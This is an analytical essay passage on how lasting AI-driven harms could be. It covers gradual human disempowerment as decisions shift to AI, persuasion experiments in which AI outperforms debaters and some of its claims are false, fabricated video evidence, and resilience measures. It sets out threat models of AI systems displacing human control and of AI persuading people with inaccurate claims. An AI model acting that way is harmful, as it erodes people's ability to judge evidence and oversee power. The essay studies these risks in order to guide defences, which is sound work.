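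"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that humans could lose influence over society without anyone planning a coup. Firms and ministries would hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so get ahead. Wages and votes would then matter less, and companies would use their growing wealth to shape the laws and culture that might have restrained them. The paper argues that the resulting loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible".

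This prediction is based on incentives, and history can't test it because every government so far has needed people. For the same reason, past recoveries are less reassuring. Germany and Japan rebuilt their institutions after foreign armies had removed the old rulers. If the most powerful states were captured, no outside army could remove their rulers.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the strikes, political movements and conflicts that usually accompany a major new technology and could slow or reverse the decline. This is a fair criticism of the claim that decline is likely, but a weaker one of the claim that it would be hard to reverse, because people would be losing the power to strike or protest. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect those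 who resist to lose out to those who don't.

The record of fallen dictatorships applies fairly well while a government still needs millions of workers, soldiers and officials, but it becomes less informative as the government relies on them less.

### A public that cannot judge evidence

The best recent experiments on AI and public opinion measure persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 18,978 conversations in total. The preprint, first released in June, comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

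In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

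AI seems to win debates by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

People barely noticed when a claim was false. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the other side had lied was 0.05, so inaccuracy explained only about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in suspicion. The experiments can't show whether AI has damaged anyone's judgement, because they have no earlier period to compare with. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do by choice.

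The effects of a single conversation mostly faded, much as bomb damage did. Among 2,782 people contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

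Repeated conversations could keep someone's opinion shifted even though the effect of each one fades. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each month, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months leaves about 46 percent of it after four months. Someone who had a conversation like this every four months would settle about 11 points from their original view just before each one and 24 points just after. These figures may be too high, because they assume that each conversation works as well as the first, and people probably tire of hearing the same case.

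Fabricated evidence can do harm even when it fools nobody. Suppose one official in ten takes bribes. A corrupt official has a 50 percent chance of appearing in a genuine video of taking a bribe, and an honest official has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in a fake one. A viewer who can't tell real videos from fakes should be about 92 percent sure that an official in such a video is corrupt. If cheap AI raises the chance of a fake to 25 percent, the viewer should be only 18 percent sure. This makes it easier to smear honest officials and lets corrupt ones dismiss real footage.

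The genuine videos and the people who can check them still exist. A newsroom or court that caught 98 percent of the fakes would restore the viewer's confidence to 92 percent, if the viewer trusted it. So this loss is easier to repair than it first appears if trusted checkers survive, but much harder without them. Evidence from Spain and East Germany suggests that distrust can last, but both had secret denunciations and punishment, so they are weak guides to how long it would last in a public that has too much to check.

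### Can people adapt while AI stays in use?

A society can sometimes reduce the harm from a problem without removing its cause. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi gives the example of cars. Road deaths rose with traffic for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped.

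Bernardi and his colleagues divide adaptation to AI into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. With fraudulent emails, for example, police can prosecute the senders, better filters can stop the messages, and insurers can repay the victims. The historical studies of bombing are mostly about remedy, but avoidance and defence matter at least as much when the cause of the damage continues.

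In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for this approach. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did, and propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main protection against catastrophe. Their later essay argues that restricting access to AI is brittle because one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it. They point out that software for finding security flaws has been "superhuman" for years, and that defenders gained from it because they could use it too.

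Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to resilience covers institutions as well as equipment. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, lists protecting democratic institutions as one of four kinds of resilience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have been clearer about the value of resilience against "more diffuse risks". They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

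The main disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become far more capable. Road safety took decades to develop, but cars did not redesign themselves during that time. A defence that takes five years to build protects people most of the time if the threat changes every twenty years, but it is out of date before it is finished if the threat changes every year.

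Kulveit and colleagues argue that repairing one institution can weaken another. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. The payments could still be worth making, but this suggests that people would also need some protection from the government that pays them.

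Slow damage to institutions can also make a later physical disaster worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how smaller disruptions can weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A country might ordinarily recover from losing part of its grid, but not if it had stopped training engineers years before.

### Could AI speed up the rebuilding?

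AI might help people design buildings, find spare parts and teach lost skills. In the growth model used earlier, destroying half the capital cuts output from 100 to 79. If AI then raised productivity by 20 percent, output would rise to 95, close to its level before the destruction. But an undamaged economy with the same AI would produce 120, so the damaged one would still produce 21 percent less.

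A city would return to its earlier growth path sooner only if AI made productivity grow faster. If technical progress rose from 2 to 4 percent a year, the gap between the city and that path would halve in about 10 years instead of 13. This would help, but only modestly, because people would still have to pay for the new buildings.

AI could help repair institutions too, for instance by checking documents or teaching skills that few people still have. It would help least with problems it caused. A captured government would control the AI its citizens needed, and people who distrust AI-made evidence may not trust AI to verify it.

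### When physical damage is worse

Physical damage can be at least as hard to reverse as other kinds. An engineered virus could leave every building standing and kill the people who know how to run them. A worldwide disaster would also leave no undamaged region to send help. Extinction is the extreme case, and Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that it would make all other efforts at resilience meaningless.

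It is more useful to sort losses by whether the cause has stopped and whether the people, knowledge and institutions needed for repair survive somewhere than by whether the loss is physical. A destroyed substation usually meets both conditions, while a global pandemic might not meet the second. Some institutional damage also meets both, such as a corrupted land register when another office has a copy.

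### What to protect

How long a loss lasts should affect how much people spend to prevent it. To use invented numbers, if a grid attack has a 10 percent chance of happening and would reduce output by 5 percent for two years, the expected loss is 1 percent of a year's output. A 0.5 percent chance of a captured government that reduces output by 20 percent for forty years has an expected loss of 4 percent, even though it is twenty times less likely. Lost output would also be a small part of what people suffered. Protecting the grid might still come first if it is much cheaper.

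Backups are the simplest protection for anything people can copy or store. Utilities can keep manual switches and spare transformers, and archives can keep offline copies in several countries. The Fogbank case showed that samples are worth keeping as well as documents.

**Independent institutions** are harder to maintain because they can look separate while relying on the same system. If three newsrooms each miss 10 percent of fakes for unrelated reasons, one fake in a thousand gets past all three, but one in ten does if they all check with the same AI model. The same applies to courts, auditors and election officials who depend on one supplier. All these institutions also need the authority to stop using a harmful system, or a temporary problem can become permanent.

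Human skill needs regular practice, but practising without AI can worsen results. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 9 percentage points, having doctors work without it for one patient in five lowers the average rate by almost 2 points. Hospitals could avoid most of that loss by having doctors practise on recorded procedures, or by letting them inspect the bowel alone before the AI checks for anything they missed. Hospitals could also measure doctors' unaided performance every year, so that they notice a decline while experienced colleagues are still there to teach.
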